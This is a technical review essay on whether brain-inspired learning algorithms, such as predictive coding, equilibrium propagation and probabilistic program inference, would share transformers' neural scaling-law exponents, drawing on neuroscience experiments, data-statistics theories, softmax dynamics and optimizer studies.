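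Equilibrium propagation approaches the gradient differently. It applies to networks whose activities settle into a state of low energy, and it has two phases, which Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, describe. The network first settles with only the input fixed. An extra term in the energy then nudges the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. For a connection between neurons i and j, the update is

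**Δw_ij ∝ (s_i s_j after the nudge − s_i s_j before it) / β**

where s is activity and β is the strength of the nudge. As β shrinks towards zero, this difference approaches the true gradient.

The result requires the network to reach a steady state in both phases. It also requires symmetry, meaning that the same small push on either of two neurons must have exactly the same effect on the other. Standard versions achieve this by giving each connection the same strength in both directions, which brings back much of the weight transport problem. Kendall shows that this symmetry can hold in a somewhat more realistic neuron model, but only at a steady state, whereas real neurons keep firing. Kendall's best results came from a nudge of about 0.9, much larger than the vanishingly small nudge the theory assumes.

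Depth has been the main practical obstacle for predictive coding. Qi and colleagues report that predictive coding networks lose accuracy beyond five to seven layers. The prediction errors near the output are orders of magnitude larger than those in the early layers, so the early layers receive almost no learning signal. They reduced the problem by boosting the errors as they reached each layer and by using the original forward-pass predictions in the weight update, which they admit makes the method less biologically plausible. Innocenti trained networks of more than 100 layers by changing how their weights and activities scale with size, and also proved that this version converges to backpropagation in a limit. Both results suggest that predictive coding networks get deeper partly by becoming more like backpropagation.

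Departing from the gradient may also help, however. Innocenti shows that predictive coding implicitly uses the curvature of the loss, which plain gradient descent ignores, and that its updates are less likely to vanish in some deep networks. An approximate rule could therefore need more or fewer updates than backpropagation. A disadvantage that stayed the same at every network size would probably make the scaling law's coefficient worse, but if the rule's approximation of the gradient became less accurate as networks got deeper, the exponent could get worse too.

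### Algorithms different in kind

Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* mentions a fundamentally different algorithm "involving probabilistic program inference", though only as an illustration. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, and running it produces artificial data. Inference works backwards from real data to the choices, or the programs, that probably produced it. Suppose a learner is comparing two short programs, one that picks a random even number from 2 to 100 and one that picks a random power of two from 2 to 64. The learner sees the numbers 2, 8 and 64. There are 50 even numbers in the first range but only six powers of two in the second, so the second program was (50/6)³, or about 580, times as likely to produce those examples. The learner raises the odds of the second program over the first by the same factor. It computes no gradient, and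 the result of its learning is a piece of code.

ProbComp (2026), a research project on probabilistic computing, aims to scale up such systems as others have scaled up neural networks. Engineers write some of the code, and the systems learn some from data and generate some from natural language. The project also uses deep learning, so the two approaches are less separate than Byrnes's assumption implies. In a version without deep learning, however, it would be unclear what to count as N. One line of code can replace a million stored numbers, and adding lines doesn't improve a program as steadily as adding parameters improves a network. The equivalence argument doesn't apply here, because the two learners have no common set of parameters to update.

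### What neuroscience says about the cortex

Nobody knows how the cortex works out which synapses to change (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*; Francioni and colleagues). Francioni and colleagues have nevertheless produced some of the most direct evidence. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex and linked them to a screen. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. The researchers therefore knew, as they normally can't, which neurons should become more active and which less.

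The team compared the activity near each neuron's cell body with the activity in its distant dendrites, the branches that receive feedback from other areas. While the pattern was approaching the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful group and weak in the unhelpful one, and this reversed while the pattern was moving away. All six mice showed the effect. A single reward signal sent to every neuron would have affected both groups alike. When they activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, the neuron-specific signals disappeared and learning was poor.

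This is good evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from joint activity and a general reward signal, but much weaker evidence for backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. The inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which might have disrupted learning by itself. More importantly, the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so the experiment didn't test whether error signals travel back through many layers. Mark Harnett, who led the team, still considers it an open question how similar the cortex's method is to backpropagation, according to an account by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

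O'Reilly is far more confident. In his theory, the cortex makes a prediction in the first half of a cycle of about 200 milliseconds and receives the outcome in the second half. The change in each neuron's activity between the two halves carries the error, so the cortex needs no separate error neurons. An experiment by O'Reilly and colleagues on pairs of connected neurons supports one part of this theory. The synapse strengthened when both neurons went from 25 spikes a second to 50, and weakened when they went from 50 to 25. A steady rate of 25 or 50 produced no net change, although a simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening at a steady 50.

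That experiment tested single synapses outside a living brain, and shows only that they respond to the right quantity. O'Reilly argues more broadly that the cortex must use something close to backpropagation, because nothing else has scaled to powerful intelligence. This argument can't help settle whether a different algorithm would scale, because it assumes that none would. O'Reilly's theory also relies on separate phases, which Francioni and colleagues consider implausible. They think the cortex separates feedback in space, by receiving it in the dendrites.

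Computer models show that dendrites could compute the errors a network needs to learn. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a network under strict biological constraints that assigned credit across several layers. Each dendrite computes an error as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from nearby cells. Greedy and colleagues' model achieves something similar with bursts of spikes. Both models show that circuits like those in the cortex could learn this way, but not that the cortex does.

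In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime, with the brainstem and hypothalamus as the main exceptions. One argument is that many areas of the cortex have a similar structure but do very different jobs, as a single learning algorithm would allow. Another is that some circuits seem to mix their inputs at random, so later circuits have to learn what the mixtures mean.

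A commenter with a neuroscience background objected that some neurons in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles in animals that have never seen anything. The commenter argued that evolution would very likely favour such a head start. Byrnes replied that inherited architecture can favour some patterns even if the weights start out random, as in networks designed for images. The commenter eventually accepted that a learner starting from scratch could plausibly reach a similar end state.

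If the brain learns from scratch, it would start out comparable to an untrained deep network, but its learning rule could still be different. Byrnes doubts that neurons pass errors through many layers, but is sure that they can do so for one. A fixed layer that mixes inputs at random, followed by a single layer that learns from errors, would not need to pass errors through many layers. This circuit could follow the exact gradient for its one trainable layer, and would differ from a deep network mainly in architecture.

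### Which differences leave the question open

For a given architecture, a learning rule that computes the exact gradient follows the same scaling law in parameters and data as backpropagation. Learning with surrogate gradients very probably does too. Spiking neurons are a change of architecture, so they could alter the law's constants, as any new deep learning design could, but nothing about them suggests a different kind of law.

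For algorithms that approximate gradients, the question narrows to whether the approximation gets worse as networks grow, which experiments can answer. How purely local rules scale is more open in theory, since no result ties them to backpropagation. But they are unlikely to help Byrnes's case, because without error information there is little reason to expect them to need less data than a deep network on the same task. The scaling question is fully open only for fundamentally different algorithms, which is the case Byrnes assumed.

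If O'Reilly is right, the cortex's learning rule gives little reason to expect different scaling exponents. Byrnes's conclusion could still hold, because the equivalence argument applies to learners with the same architecture and data. A brain is wired differently from a transformer and also chooses much of its own experience by deciding where to look and what to try.

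## The argument that the data set the exponent

One reply to Byrnes is that the exponent in a scaling law may depend little on the learner. On this argument, the statistics of the data, such as how often each fact comes up, determine how fast loss falls as the amount of data grows, and any competent learner trained on the same data faces the same statistics. If both premises are true, a brain-like algorithm and a transformer would have the same data exponent, though one could still have a much better coefficient.

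*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the phenomena behind scaling laws are truly universal, they "must reside in the data itself". *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) extends the idea to animals. Rats in mazes, telegraph operators, aircraft factories and early neural networks all produced similar learning curves, and Novikov takes this to rule out physiology as the explanation. On this view, the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner.

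However, similar shapes are much weaker evidence than equal exponents. Losses that fall as D^−0.1 and D^−0.4 both give smooth, flattening curves, but halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data with an exponent of −0.1 and less than six times as much with −0.4.

### Learning unrelated facts

The argument is strongest when the data consist of unrelated facts. Suppose each sample shows the learner one fact, chosen at random, and the kth most common fact has frequency p_k proportional to k^−(1+a). Rare facts make up more of the data when a is smaller. The learner memorises each fact the first time it appears and makes errors only on facts it has not yet seen. Marcus Hutter analysed this learner in *Learning Curve Theory*.

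The chance that fact k fails to appear in n samples is (1 − p_k)^n. The probability that the next sample shows an unseen fact is therefore

**Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n**

A fact has almost certainly appeared if its frequency is well above 1/n, and almost certainly hasn't if its frequency is well below 1/n. The boundary is where k^−(1+a) is about 1/n, so the learner knows roughly the n^(1/(1+a)) most common facts. The frequencies of all the facts beyond rank k add up to an amount proportional to k^−a, so the unseen share falls as

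**n^(−a/(1+a))**

With a = 1, the exponent is one half, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the unseen share tenfold. Hutter's coefficient for this case is about 0.89, which gives an error of 0.9% after 10,000 samples and 0.09% after a million. With a = 0.5, the exponent is one third, so the same tenfold cut takes 1,000 times as much data.

No passive learner can beat this exponent, because knowing one fact gives no information about another. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) observes that no learning rule can reliably reduce its error on a pattern that never appears in its training data. The paper also shows that the exponent stays the same if the learner has to see each fact several times. A network that needs 100 exposures to each fact would need about 100 times as much data as a brain that remembers everything after one, but both would improve at the same rate.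 A learner that chose what to look up could escape the limit, since it would change how often it met each fact.

The same memorising learner can have a different curve on different data. If there are K equally common facts, the unseen share falls exponentially, as about e^(−n/K). If the facts' frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the unseen share falls as 1/n. So the first premise is true for this learner.

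Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same reasoning to neural networks and extend it to model size. They suppose that a network learns discrete facts or skills, called quanta. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters and the network learns the most useful ones first, loss falls as N^−a with model size and as D^(−a/(1+a)) with data. They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

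Real language models fit the theory less well. The Epoch AI fit gives a parameter exponent of 0.35, from which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quanta model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which are proportional to data when a model reads each text once.

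The argument is also weaker for model size than for data, and Byrnes's claim was about both. In Zou and colleagues' version of the theory, the parameter exponent equals *a* times an efficiency factor that depends on the architecture. A brain-like learner could therefore have a different parameter exponent even if the data fully determined its data exponent.

A more basic problem, which both Hutter and Novikov acknowledge of their models, is that the memorising learner never generalises, whereas a language model can finish a sentence it has never seen. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) examined whether the frequencies still determine the exponent when the data have a grammar. It used artificial languages in which a symbol expands into a group of smaller symbols, each of which expands again, until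 the result is a string of tokens. Some expansion rules were more common than others, with frequencies proportional to k^−(1+a).

When networks had to identify the original symbol from the tokens, their error eventually fell with the exponent a/(1+a), as in the unseen-facts calculation. But the large-scale exponent depended on the layers of the grammar, not on a, when they had to predict the last token in the string. Language models learn by predicting tokens, so the frequencies of facts may be the wrong statistic for predicting their exponent.

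### From the statistics of text to an exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues proposed better statistics in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory is based on the idea that more training text lets a model use words further back. A word 50 tokens back is usually less useful for predicting the next word than one two tokens back, so a model needs more examples to learn how to use it.

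They measured how quickly this information weakens. For each distance n, they counted how often every token followed every other token n positions later, and subtracted the frequency expected by chance. This gave a large table for each distance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the table, its largest singular value, fell with distance as

**n^−β**

This β describes correlations in the text and is not the data exponent in L(N, D).

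They also estimated the conditional entropy, H_n. This is how uncertain an ideal reader would be about the next token after seeing only the previous n tokens, so it is the lowest loss that any learner can reach with that much context. It approaches a limit, H_∞, as the context gets longer:

**H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ**

These two statistics are enough to derive the data exponent. A learner with D tokens can only estimate how often each pair of tokens occurs, and its estimates have random errors proportional to 1/√D. It can detect a pattern at distance n only if n^−β is larger than this noise, which requires D to be at least proportional to n^(2β). The longest context it can use is therefore

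**n_max ∝ D^(1/(2β))**

If the learner makes good use of everything within that context, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n_max. Substituting n_max into the formula for the entropy gives

**L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))**

The team tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
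|---|---|---|
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (conditional entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent of trained models, fitted to the first five points (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the reducible loss by about 35%. The trained transformers closely matched the prediction on both collections. When the team fitted 12 points on TinyStories instead of five, the interval for the fitted exponent fell to 0.149–0.175, which barely overlaps the prediction. They expected a mismatch with more data, because the usable context eventually reaches the longest passage the model can read.

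A second test compared the curves of loss against amount of data for each context length n, which differ greatly. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing each amount of data by n^(2β) should put them all on a single curve. It did, although for one type of transformer on TinyStories the match looked best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured value.

This is much better evidence for the first premise than the unseen-facts calculation, since it concerns real text and the prediction has no parameters tuned to the data curve. But the team had to estimate γ from the losses of their best trained models, because they could not count enough long passages to calculate the conditional entropy directly. Models with quite different designs, including one that predicts from counts of token sequences, gave matching entropy curves, so γ probably describes the text.

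The exponents are well below the 0.37 of the Epoch AI fit, perhaps partly because the team fitted the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part. The longest usable context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, slightly less than a paragraph. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of more than 100,000 tokens, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism limits them.

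If the theory is correct, it also weakens the comparison between brains and language models. The same kinds of network had different exponents on children's stories and encyclopedia articles. A child learns from sights, sounds and conversation, which presumably have another exponent. Byrnes could then be right that a brain and a language model have different scaling laws even if they used the same algorithm.

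### What a competent learner has to do

The formula applies only to learners that quickly master the structure within their usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues describe the remaining error within that context as falling in proportion to D^−δ, where δ depends on the learner. The overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). On TinyStories, a learner with a δ of 0.1 would have a data exponent of 0.1, however far back it could detect patterns. The transformers learned quickly enough for the formula to apply, with a δ above 0.185 for every context length up to 12 tokens.

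Cagnetta and colleagues expect three kinds of learner to fail: n-gram models, which predict from counts of short token sequences; kernel methods, which compare inputs using a fixed measure of similarity; and shallow networks. The difficulty is the number of possible contexts. With the 8,192-token vocabulary in their experiments, there are about 67 million possible pairs of tokens and 550 billion possible triples. An n-gram model has to learn about each sequence separately, whereas a deep network can learn that "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" play similar roles and apply what it knows about one to sentences containing the other.

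*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) discusses a conjecture that deep networks need far fewer examples than shallow ones to learn certain artificial grammars. These grammars have L levels, and each symbol has m possible expansions into s smaller symbols. A deep network should need a number of examples proportional to m^L, and a shallow one a number proportional to m^(s^L). With three levels, ten expansions per symbol and two symbols in each expansion, m^L is 1,000 and m^(s^L) is 100 million.

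People form categories and reuse them in new sentences, so the brain probably meets the condition, but brain-inspired methods might not. A method that trains its intermediate layers, such as predictive coding, has a good chance of meeting it if its updates stay accurate in deep networks. Byrnes is confident that neurons can implement a simple circuit with a fixed random layer followed by one trainable layer, but that circuit looks much more like a kernel method. If it were the whole algorithm, its exponent would probably be worse than a transformer's. Byrnes would then be right that the scaling laws differ, but the algorithm would need more data than forecasts assume, and the difference would grow at lower losses.

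A learner doesn't have to be a neural network to meet the condition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate data by removing noise, with an algorithm that groups symbols with similar correlations. On a two-level artificial grammar, both needed about the same number of examples. The test is small, but this is the kind of result the data argument predicts for two very different algorithms.

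### Whether a learner can get past the threshold

The noise threshold is the weakest part of the derivation as a limit on all possible learners. It marks when correlations between pairs of individual tokens become detectable, but a learner might have better evidence. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, use stronger correlations in artificial grammars than transformers do, and so improve faster. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore leave room for "an as-yet undiscovered universality class of architectures and learning algorithms" with larger exponents on real language.

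A learner can find stronger correlations between hidden categories than between tokens. The correlation between two symbols in these grammars weakens with every link that separates them in the tree of expansions. The parents of two distant tokens are separated by fewer links than the tokens are, so a learner that has worked out the parents has a clearer signal. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) analyses networks that do something similar by predicting their own internal representations of the missing data. The number of examples they need is proportional to m³, however many levels the grammar has, compared with m^(L+1) for networks that predict tokens. With ten expansions per symbol (m = 10) and six levels (L = 6), m³ is 1,000 and m^(L+1) is ten million.

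This result is encouraging for brain-like learners, because each layer in predictive coding also predicts the activity of another. But the grammars are far more regular than English, since every sentence has a tree of the same shape and a group of symbols can have only one parent. Cagnetta and colleagues caution that even the advantage of convolutional networks may not carry over to natural language.

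A brain might also get past the threshold by using information from outside the text. A child who sees a dog while hearing the word "dog" doesn't have to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. Exponents measured on text would then be a poor guide to how fast the child learns language. This wouldn't contradict the theory, since the child's data would include the sight of the dog.

### Power laws without power-law data

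Both the unseen-facts calculation and the text theory derive a power law for the loss from power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data don't. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which neither the links nor their frequencies followed a power law. They generated sequences by moving from point to point at random, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters.

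Sampling error is enough to produce a power law in a task like this. The task amounts to estimating a table of probabilities, and doing so by counting gives an expected excess loss proportional to 1/D. The first premise therefore needs a small amendment, since the loss can follow a power law even if the data contain none. The comparison with counting is also evidence against the argument's conclusion, because the transformers had a data exponent of 0.75 instead of 1. With those exponents, cutting the excess loss to a tenth would take ten times as much data by counting and about 22 times as much with a transformer.

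Another experiment in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the argument. The team replaced real text with text generated by simpler and simpler models, ending with one in which each token depended only on the previous one. As the text got simpler, the parameter exponent changed steadily, but the data exponent stayed at about 0.5. If the structure of language determined the data exponent, removing most of that structure should have changed it.

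In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the power law to how language models produce probabilities. A model first gives each possible token a score. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. To give one token a probability near 1, the model has to make that token's score much higher than the others, and widening the gap gets slower as training continues.

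Let s be the overall scale of the scores. As s grows, the model becomes confident about most inputs, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the top two scores are almost equal. The share of close calls is proportional to 1/s, so the loss is too. The gradient with respect to s is then proportional to 1/s². Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the gradient:

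**ds/dt ∝ 1/s²**

In the solution, s grows as t^(1/3), so the loss falls as t^(−1/3). When a model reads each text only once, training time t is proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is one third.

The explanation requires the correct probabilities to be peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens, but it doesn't require a power law in the data. When Liu and colleagues made the probabilities nearly equal, the loss in their small model fell roughly exponentially instead. They also found that in Pythia, a family of public language models, the predictions were peaked enough and the loss fell with an exponent of one third. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that softmax can have the same effect inside a transformer, where it sets the weight given to each earlier token.

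### Seven optimizers and one exponent

If the exponent of one third comes from gradient descent on a softmax, a different way of updating the parameters might change it. In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) tested seven optimizers on a network with a single softmax layer. They trained it to predict which of 128 classes a fixed "teacher" network would assign to each input, using new inputs at every step.

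The optimizers behaved differently during training. Lee and colleagues split the loss into a part due to the weights' scale being too small and a part due to their pointing in the wrong direction. With plain gradient descent, the two parts fell over time with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33. With Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08, so no single power law described the whole run.

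The differences disappeared when the team chose the best step size for each amount of data, D. The lowest achievable loss then fell as about D^(−1/3), with a fitted exponent of 0.341 for both plain gradient descent and Adam. The exponents for six of the seven optimizers were within 2.5% of one third. The seventh, SignGD, reached that range only when the team also tuned the batch size.

Their explanation is a trade-off between the two parts of the loss. Larger steps increase the scale of the weights faster but also knock them further off course. If a_r is the exponent for scale and a_t the exponent for direction, the theory predicts that

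**2a_r + a_t = 1**

and that the exponent of the tuned loss is (2a_r + a_t)/3, which is one third. All seven optimizers satisfied the first equation to within a few per cent. Changing how the step size shrank over a run lowered the loss by 30 to 60% in some cases, but with realistic limits on the step size it left the exponent at about one third.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the optimizer determines how fast a model learns per step but doesn't change the exponent for learning per sample. Ferbach and colleagues similarly found that optimizers had nearly identical exponents and different coefficients on full transformers. Lee and colleagues' result hints that brain-inspired rules that approximate the gradient may also leave the data exponent unchanged, even if they change the training process a lot. It is only weak evidence, because all seven optimizers started from the exact gradient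 and the network had one layer, whereas approximate rules mainly struggle in deep networks.

### Which account fits language models

One third is close to the data exponents from the two Chinchilla fits, 0.28 and 0.37. But a universal exponent of one third doesn't explain why models improved at different rates on TinyStories and WikiText. The text theory does, although some of the difference could come from fitting the whole loss to collections with different irreducible losses. The softmax account also requires training time to be tied to the amount of data, but those models read the same text many times.

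Both mechanisms could be at work. If each adds its own term to the loss, the term with the smaller exponent will dominate once there is enough data. We can't tell from the measured curve alone which mechanism that term comes from. Novikov points out that several mechanisms produce learning curves of the same shape, so we can infer little from a curve about what is happening inside the learner.

If the exponent comes from the text, any learner, including a brain-like one, will share it if it meets the fast-learning condition and faces the same noise threshold. If the exponent comes from softmax, language models share it because they all use softmax, and a learner without softmax could have a different one. Even then, the data would have some influence. Lee and colleagues found that the exponent would be larger than one third if fewer inputs were close calls, whichever optimizer the network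 used.

The probabilistic program learner from the previous section is a useful test case because it has no softmax and no scores to increase. When it compared "even numbers" with "powers of two", each new example made the wrong program about eight times less likely relative to the right one, so its error on that question would fall exponentially, faster than any power law. But if no program connected a fact to the others, the learner could predict it only after it had appeared in the data. On data made up mostly of such facts, its loss would fall as n^(−a/(1+a)), as it would for other learners.

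## The argument that the learner can change the exponent

The data can't fully determine the exponent, because researchers have proved or measured cases in which two learners improve at different rates on the same problem. These learners differ in how they represent their inputs, update their parameters, choose their data or search for explanations. The cases support Byrnes's objection only if a brain-like algorithm would differ from a transformer in one of these ways.

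### Fixed features and learned features

A feature is something a learner computes from its input, such as how strongly an image contains a vertical edge. A kernel method has a fixed set of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. A deep network can also change the features. Some very wide networks train in a "lazy" way that barely changes their features, so they behave like kernel methods.

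Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a mathematical model that covers both kinds of learner. One setting controls how quickly the features change, and when it is zero, the model is a kernel method. The function to learn is a sum of many components. The initial features respond strongly to some components and weakly to others, and gradient descent learns the strong ones first. A number q measures how easy the task is, and is large if most of the function lies in the strong components. With fixed features and no limit on model size, the loss after t training steps falls as t^−q. Every step uses new examples, so q is also the data exponent.

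On hard tasks, where q is below 1, a learner that can change its features keeps strengthening them, which speeds up the rest of its learning. If the loss falls as t^−χ, the strength of the features grows as t^(1−χ), and t steps achieve as much as t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. The loss must then fall as t^(−q(2−χ)). Both descriptions are correct only if χ = q(2 − χ), which gives

**χ = 2q/(1 + q)**

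| Task (q) | Exponent with fixed features | Exponent with learned features | Extra data for a tenfold cut in loss, fixed | Same, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 10 billion times | 316,000 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 100 times | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 13 times | 11 times |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |

Learning the features nearly doubles the training-time exponent on the hardest tasks. On tasks with q above 1, it lowers the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent. The model-size exponent is the same for both learners at every q, because a network that starts with N features can capture only about N components, however it trains. The compute exponent also rises on hard tasks, for example from 0.33 to 0.40 if q is 0.5 and the loss of a fully trained network falls as 1/N. In that case the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.40 instead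 of C^0.33, so the two learners should also split their compute differently between model size and training time.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. It closely predicted how fast four-layer networks learned artificial functions and image networks learned to recognise a million computer-generated handwritten digits. On five million small colour images, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster than predicted, so the theory may underestimate the benefit of learning features. The tests used plain gradient descent and did not include language.

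This is good evidence that a learner can change the data exponent. But transformers already learn their features, and so do brain-inspired methods that train every layer. A brain-like learner would differ from transformers in this respect only if its features were fixed, as in the circuit with one trainable layer, and then its exponent would be worse.

A brain-like algorithm can have a better exponent than a transformer only if the transformer's exponent isn't already the best possible. Nguyen (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated the lowest error that any learner could achieve on an artificial problem, in which the learner must imitate a network whose features range from important to trivial. A network trained with the ordinary optimizer Adam came close to the best possible exponent, so no brain-like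 algorithm could improve much on it with the same data. However, the problem was much simpler than language, and nobody has calculated the equivalent limit for English text.

One type of network can have several exponents. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) maps how the data exponent of two simple feature-learning networks depends on the amount of data and on weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The networks move from one exponent to another as the data grow, with plateaus along the way. A difference between two learners' exponents measured over a short range could therefore disappear or reverse outside that range.

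### Better optimizers

Plain gradient descent learns some combinations of parameters much faster than others. A preconditioner compensates by multiplying the gradient by a matrix that enlarges it along the slow combinations relative to the fast ones. The full natural gradient compensates completely, and on a linear problem it can reach the best solution in a single step.

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that preconditioning changes the exponent for model size. They used random-feature regression, in which the network's features are random and fixed and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions whose variance fell as a power law, and the networks had between 25 and 5,000 features. At the setting they considered closest to natural language, the fitted exponents were:

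| Optimizer | Model-size exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.118 ± 0.066 |
| Diagonal preconditioner (stand-in for AdamW) | 0.163 ± 0.069 |
| Matrix preconditioner (stand-in for Muon) | 0.308 ± 0.026 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.314 ± 0.023 |

If these exponents held at larger scales, halving the loss would take about nine times as many features with the natural gradient and over 350 times as many with gradient descent. The two methods' exponents differed by only 0.055 when the variance was spread more evenly across the dimensions, which fits the explanation that preconditioning speeds up learning in the slow directions.

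But Ramani and Jain solved the natural gradient's equations exactly and stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps at every size. At 5,000 features, gradient descent's loss was still about 86% above the best achievable, which is enough to explain nearly the whole result. They fitted the exponents to networks with 200 to 5,000 features. Over that 25-fold range, an exponent gap of 0.196 changes the loss by a factor of 25^0.196, or about 1.9. Unfinished training accounts for a factor of 1.86 at the largest size, so if gradient descent had nearly converged at 200 features, little of the gap would be left. The problem is a linear regression, so given enough steps both optimizers should reach essentially the same solution and have the same exponent.

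Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of the advantage comes from the limited budget, but reply that this regime is the one that matters in practice. Developers do stop training before their models converge, but under compute-optimal training they give larger models more data and usually more steps, whereas this experiment gave every model size the same number of steps.

#### What happens in language models

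Muon, the best-known preconditioning optimizer for language models, treats the update to each layer as a matrix and makes it about equally large in every direction. If it improved the exponent, its advantage over AdamW would grow with scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the advantage shrinks as models get larger. They carefully tuned eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best optimizers on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion parameters. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

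The advantage did grow with the amount of data when model size was fixed, so a small improvement in the data exponent remains possible. But tuning mattered more than the choice of optimizer. Changing only the learning rate, or step size, in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is more than any other optimizer's speedup over a well-tuned AdamW.

Poor tuning can also create a false difference in exponents. In the one-layer experiment by Lee and colleagues, the best step size for plain gradient descent barely changed with the amount of data, D, while Adam's fell roughly as D^−0.25. Someone who tuned both optimizers on a small dataset and kept those settings for larger ones would see Adam improve more slowly than it does when properly tuned.

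In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) did more than 250 training runs with five optimizers and first fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to each optimizer. The data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, even though Muon learned more from the same data. The difference meant little, because coefficients and exponents can offset each other in such fits. They then gave all the optimizers AdamW's constants and allowed each only two multipliers, one for parameters and one for data. They fitted this version to models below one billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with less than half the error of the separate fits.

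Muon's data multiplier was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another, meaning it learned as if it had that many times as much data. The parameter multipliers for all the optimizers were close to 1. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) likewise found compute exponents of about 0.05 for three optimizers, although Muon reached one target loss with 1.55 times less compute than AdamW. Muon therefore seems to improve the coefficient, not the exponent. That saving still gives developers good reason to use Muon, and they trained Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 with it, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026).

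#### The best case for a different exponent

The strongest theoretical result on optimizers concerns momentum, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary momentum has the same exponents as plain gradient descent in another random-feature model. The paper's new method, DANA, averages over a longer and longer history as training continues, and it has better exponents than plain gradient descent if the variance in the data is concentrated enough in a few directions. In simulations, Adam appeared to scale like plain gradient descent. DANA also had a better compute exponent than plain gradient descent when used to train LSTMs on text.

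*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a steeper data curve for Muon than for plain gradient descent in a language model with about 100 million parameters. So an optimizer can probably change the exponent relative to plain gradient descent. But the transformers behind today's scaling laws were mostly trained with Adam or AdamW, and Ferbach's 2026 comparison found nearly identical exponents for AdamW and competing optimizers on transformers.

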